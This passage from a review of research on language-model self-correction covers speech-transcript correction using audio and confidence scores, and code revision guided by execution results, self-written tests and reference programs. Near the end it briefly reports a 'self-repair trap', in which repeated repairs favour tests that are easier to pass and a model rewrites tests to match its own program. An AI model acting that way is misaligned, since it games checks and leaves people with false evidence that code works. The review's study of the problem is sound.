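Compared with text-only correction, adding the audio reduced damage by 1.72 percentage points and repairs by 0.74, a net benefit of 0.98. But it also left 1.08 points more extra words, which cancelled the benefit. Many extra words came from spelling compounds as two words, such as "post operative". These accounted for 77 of the 182 extra words in the drafts, 40 after text-only correction and 80 after correction with audio. Gemini also transcribed more hesitations, such as "uh", when it had the audio. A scoring method that ignored compounds and hesitations might therefore favour the audio.

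However, some of the lost repairs were real. Gemini used its own knowledge to change "forxa" to the drug name "forxiga" when it didn't have the audio, but left the error when it did.

The audio reduced repairs to Gemini's own transcripts in all three sets but increased repairs to the separate recogniser's. On medical dictation, the share of words repaired in the recogniser's transcripts rose from 2.06% to 3.31%. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that the recording added little information when Gemini had already transcribed it, but provided new evidence about another system's transcript.

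The prompts also differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the audio. The text-only prompt for the recogniser's transcripts forbade adding or deleting words, while the audio prompt encouraged the model to trust the recording over the transcript. Part of the increase in repairs may come from the looser audio prompt. The prompts are unlikely to explain why Gemini spoiled fewer transcripts with audio, because the text-only prompts were stricter.

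Gemini may also have avoided damage by transcribing the recording again and largely ignoring the draft. On medical dictation, a second transcription with a new prompt and no draft lowered the word error rate by 2.53 points, compared with 0.79 when Gemini also saw its draft. Seeing the draft may have led Gemini to repeat its earlier errors.

For two other models, access to the audio wasn't enough to prevent damage. Voxtral, an open-weight model, rarely edited its own transcripts without audio. Adding the audio increased its repairs in all six comparisons but didn't consistently reduce damage. GPT Audio received both the recogniser's transcript and the recording, yet it raised the WER by more than eight points on two of the three sets and introduced errors into 21.3% and 31.4% of the error-free transcripts in those sets. The audio may reduce damage mainly in models that otherwise edit too much,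 but two models that fit this explanation imperfectly can't establish it.

### Telling the corrector which words are doubtful

A recogniser's confidence scores are another source of evidence, and they don't require a corrector that can process audio. In *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures* (2024), Naderi, Hermann and colleagues used these scores to decide which sentences to correct. Their recogniser, Whisper, writes each word as one or more tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a probability. The researchers averaged the token probabilities within each word to score it, and sent a sentence to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 only if its lowest-scoring word fell below 0.7. The table gives results for clean audiobook recordings.

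| Whisper model | Sentences sent | WER of drafts | With GPT-3.5 | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 86.6% | 8.13% | 6.55% | 5.65% |
| Medium | 64.3% | 4.27% | 3.42% | 3.54% |
| Large V3 | 53.0% | 2.78% | 2.86% | 3.21% |

Correction helped the two weaker recognisers and slightly harmed the strongest. The gate still sent more than half of Large V3's sentences to the corrector. GPT-4 was the better corrector for the weakest recogniser but the worse one for the strongest, so a more capable corrector didn't solve the problem.

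Hernandez and colleagues gave the scores to the corrector instead. They studied dysarthria, a group of speech disorders in which neurological damage makes words less distinct. Their recogniser divides a recording into short frames and assigns a probability p to each of V possible tokens in every frame. A basic confidence score for a frame is

1 + (1 / ln V) × Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all V tokens. The score is 1 when the recogniser gives one token all the probability, and 0 when every token is equally likely. With 1,000 tokens, an even split between two of them still scores 0.90, so a high score does not rule out real uncertainty. Recognisers also tend to be overconfident, so the researchers used a related formula with an adjustable exponent, and combined the frame scores into a word score by taking their mean, minimum or product.

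The prompt lists each word with its score, as in "HOW[1.00] MANY[0.85] RAFELLES[0.61]", and includes an explanation that words with lower scores are more likely to be wrong. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 130,000 pairs of transcripts and references from people with Parkinson's disease. They also trained a version without the scores and tested it with and without a gate. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for each approach, using the best gate threshold for each set.

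| Test set | Unedited | No scores | Word-level gate | Scores in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that many participants read | 15.64% | 4.69% | 4.55% | 4.95% |
| Individual commands and spontaneous speech | 9.94% | 10.56% | 9.87% | 9.48% |
| TORGO | 10.83% | 20.01% | 10.73% | 10.58% |

All three correctors did well on the first set, probably in part because they had seen many of the same sentences during training. On TORGO, a separate collection whose speakers include people with cerebral palsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, the corrector without scores nearly doubled the WER. The unfamiliar speech and sentences seem more likely to explain this damage than a shortage of identity pairs, because the training transcripts came from running the recogniser on all the recordings and so presumably included many that needed no change.

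With the confidence scores, the corrector kept "teased", which had a score of 0.99. It also changed "what Apple trained at" to "what Apple trading at", which is what the speaker said. The version without scores wrote "what's" to make the phrase grammatical.

The scores clearly prevented most of the damage on TORGO, but the evidence that they improved on the unedited transcripts is weak. The 10.58% came from the best of 12 ways of calculating confidence. The calculation that worked best on the other two sets gave 11.37% on TORGO, slightly worse than leaving the transcripts unedited. The scores also come from the recogniser that produced the draft, so when it is confident in a wrong word, the high score makes the corrector less likely to change it.

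### Running a program instead of only criticising it

Programs can be checked more directly, by running them. Self-Debug does this and gives the model the results to use in its revision. In Self-Refine, the model only reads and criticises its draft. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compared the two methods using seven models on three sets of Python problems. For each model and problem, both methods revised the same first program.

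| Method | Combinations that gained | No change | Combinations that lost | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debug | 16 | 5 | 0 | +9.57 points |
| *Self-Refine* | 4 | 1 | 16 | −8.07 points |

*Self-Debug* rarely damaged correct programs, while *Self-Refine* often broke more programs than it repaired. *Self-Refine* also used more tokens. Execution results helped only when a model used the failures to produce a working repair.

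*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes the damage done when critics judge code without running it. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, critics reported faults that didn't exist in working programs, and models introduced bugs while trying to fix them. Using a smaller model as the critic made the problem worse and raised the total cost, because the loops of criticism and revision ran longer.

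Running the program prevents this kind of damage partly because a typical self-debugging loop stops as soon as the tests pass. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found that revision made programs from small models worse overall if the loop didn't stop early. The error messages helped most when they located the fault precisely, as with an undefined variable, and less when they reported only that an answer was 3 instead of 5.

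More specific evidence can help with such errors. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) tested models on writing regular expressions, patterns that match some strings of text and reject others. Models solved 27 of 30 tasks within four turns when shown strings that their pattern had wrongly matched or rejected. They solved 7 when told only how many tests had failed, and 8 when asked to correct themselves without any evidence. The revisions still did some damage along the way, causing 99 breaks and 311 fixes.

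### Tests that reject correct programs

Most programming tasks don't come with a complete set of tests, so many systems have the model write its own. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write ten tests per problem and then revise any program that failed. They repeated the experiment with the benchmark's own tests. The models saw each failed test's input, expected output and actual output. The table gives the share of correct programs after up to two revisions on HumanEval+, a set of basic Python problems with extensive tests.

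| Model | First program | After benchmark tests | After self-written tests | Self-written test sets with no wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 45% |

Every model's accuracy rose with the benchmark's tests and fell with tests the model wrote itself. About 90% of the expected outputs in GPT-4o's tests were correct, but a program had to pass every test, so one wrong expected output was enough to reject a correct program. This would have happened on about four problems in ten. Since most first programs were correct, these false alarms had many opportunities to make a correct program worse.

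Detailed feedback also made wrong tests more harmful. When Claude learned only that its program had failed, two rounds of revision with self-written tests lowered its accuracy to 86.6%. When it also saw the details, its accuracy fell to 79.3%. With the benchmark's tests, adding the details raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.5%. A specific expected output helps a model find a real bug, but if that output is wrong, the model may break its program to match it.

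Self-written tests showed more promise on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are harder and fewer first programs are correct. The researchers also had models examine the values a program computes as it runs, without telling the models whether the program passed. This avoids misleading pass/fail verdicts and gave promising results on both easy and hard problems.

### ExeCRE: checking the source of the tests

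Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, try to estimate how reliable feedback is before using it. Their system gets its tests from a reference program, written by the model to solve the same problem by brute force. Such a program may be too slow to submit, but it is often easier to get right. The system works as follows:

1. The model writes ten brute-force programs and describes the format of valid inputs.
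2. The system generates hundreds of random inputs and runs every program on them.
3. For each input, it records which programs gave the most common output.
4. From this record, a statistical method called Dawid–Skene estimates how reliable each program is.
5. If the best program's reliability is at least 0.95, its outputs become tests. Otherwise, the loop uses only the public tests that came with the problem.

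Dawid–Skene was designed to combine judgements from people who make different kinds of mistakes. Applied to programs, it alternates between estimating which group of programs is right on each input and estimating each program's error rates, until the estimates stop changing.

This can work better than a simple vote. Dong and colleagues give the example of a coupon that requires a subtotal of at least 25 and at least three items. Three programs apply the rule correctly, two wrongly require a subtotal above 25, and two wrongly require more than three items. When the subtotal is exactly 25 and there are exactly three items, the four faulty programs reject the coupon and outvote the three correct ones. Over three test inputs, voting gives the correct programs an average score of 13/21 and the faulty ones 11/21. Dawid–Skene separates the two groups much more clearly because it also uses the programs'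 disagreements on the other inputs.

The researchers tested ExeCRE on 182 LiveCodeBench problems and compared it with TextGrad, a loop that relies on a language model's criticism. The table shows how often each method gave misleading feedback on a correct program. The number of correct first programs is calculated from each model's initial accuracy.

| Model | Correct first programs | Misleading feedback: TextGrad | Misleading feedback: ExeCRE | Accuracy: first / TextGrad / ExeCRE |
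|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 114 | 113.2 | 14.0 | 62.7% / 69.9% / 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | about 50 | 50.4 | 7.4 | 27.4% / 31.5% / 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 30 | 30.0 | 1.2 | 16.3% / 19.4% / 21.0% |

TextGrad apparently generated needless criticism of nearly every correct program, yet it still raised accuracy, so most of that criticism must have led to harmless changes or none. This also explains why ExeCRE removed at least 85% of the misleading feedback but raised accuracy by only one to three points over TextGrad. Fewer needless revisions still reduce computation and the amount of changed code that people have to review.

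ExeCRE can't guarantee that its tests are right. With GPT-5.2, about 11% of the reference programs it adopted were wrong. The statistical method assumes that programs make mistakes independently, but programs from the same model can share a bug, and the random inputs may not reveal it. Dong and colleagues found no clear rise in wrong adoptions when more of the faulty programs behaved alike, though they acknowledge that a widely shared bug could still go undetected.

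### Another model's help can add damage

More information in the prompt isn't always better evidence. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write programs for 960 basic Python tasks and kept the 357 that passed their tests. Llama then revised each program twice, once given only the task and the program, and once also given a "helper artifact" written by Mistral. The instructions and tests were the same both times.

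| | Revision without helper | Revision with helper |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that stopped passing | 28 of 357 | 100 of 357 |
| Damage rate | 7.8% | 28.0% |

The helper artifact increased the damage rate by 20.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.4 to 24.9. Seventeen programs failed after both revisions, 83 failed only with the helper, and 11 failed only without it. The artifact came from a different model, so it was more independent of the draft than Llama's own criticism would have been. But it wasn't produced by running the program, and nothing else in the prompt indicated that the program already worked.

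The experiment doesn't show whether the artifact would do harm overall, because it left out the 603 programs that had failed at first. To offset the 72 additional losses, the artifact would have to repair 72 more of those programs, raising the correction rate by about 12 percentage points. A gate that left passing programs alone would avoid the losses.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* compared revision based on the latest critique with revision based on the full record of the model's earlier attempts. The full record didn't significantly improve recovery, and it lowered recovery by 7.5 points on a set of difficult programming problems.

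### Independence, reliability and coverage

Evidence is most useful when it doesn't share the draft's mistakes. A model that misunderstands a problem may write a wrong program and a test that the program passes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, discusses a system designed to deal with such shared mistakes. Repairing a test can also introduce the program's mistakes into it. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) describes a "self-repair trap", in which repeated repairs can favour tests that are easier to pass. If a model rewrites a test to match its program, passing that test is no longer evidence that the program is correct.

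If a loop revises only programs that fail a test, incomplete tests let some faulty programs pass, which lowers the correction rate. Wrong tests send correct programs for revision, which can raise the damage rate. When most drafts are good, discarding a doubtful test may be better than keeping it for coverage.

Results from *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) fit this reasoning. One form of test feedback triggered revisions of 252 of 465 programs. Hidden tests of both function and security showed that these revisions fixed 80 programs and broke none. But on one benchmark, many programs had already passed the visible tests, so nothing triggered a revision.

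Some systems check a test before acting on it. *ExecCritic* (2026) deals with reported bugs, where the original program is presumably faulty. It starts a repair only if a newly written test runs properly and fails on the original program. This filters out tests that miss the bug, but a test can also fail because its expected output is wrong. During training and evaluation, the researchers could also check that the test accepted a known correct repair, but no such repair exists when the system is in use. Test results can also become outdated, since they apply only to the version of the program that the system ran. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) therefore studies the effect of linking each piece of evidence to the version it applies to.

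Incomplete tests are more dangerous when they decide whether a revision is accepted, because a revision that introduces a new fault can still pass. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a faulty program that decodes messages from a tracking device. The correct repair was a single check that enough data remained before the program read a status value. The language model added six checks, three of them unnecessary. Another made the program skip the timestamp when a message was cut short, then read part of the timestamp as the status. The resulting position record was wrong, but the program passed every test because none included a shortened message.
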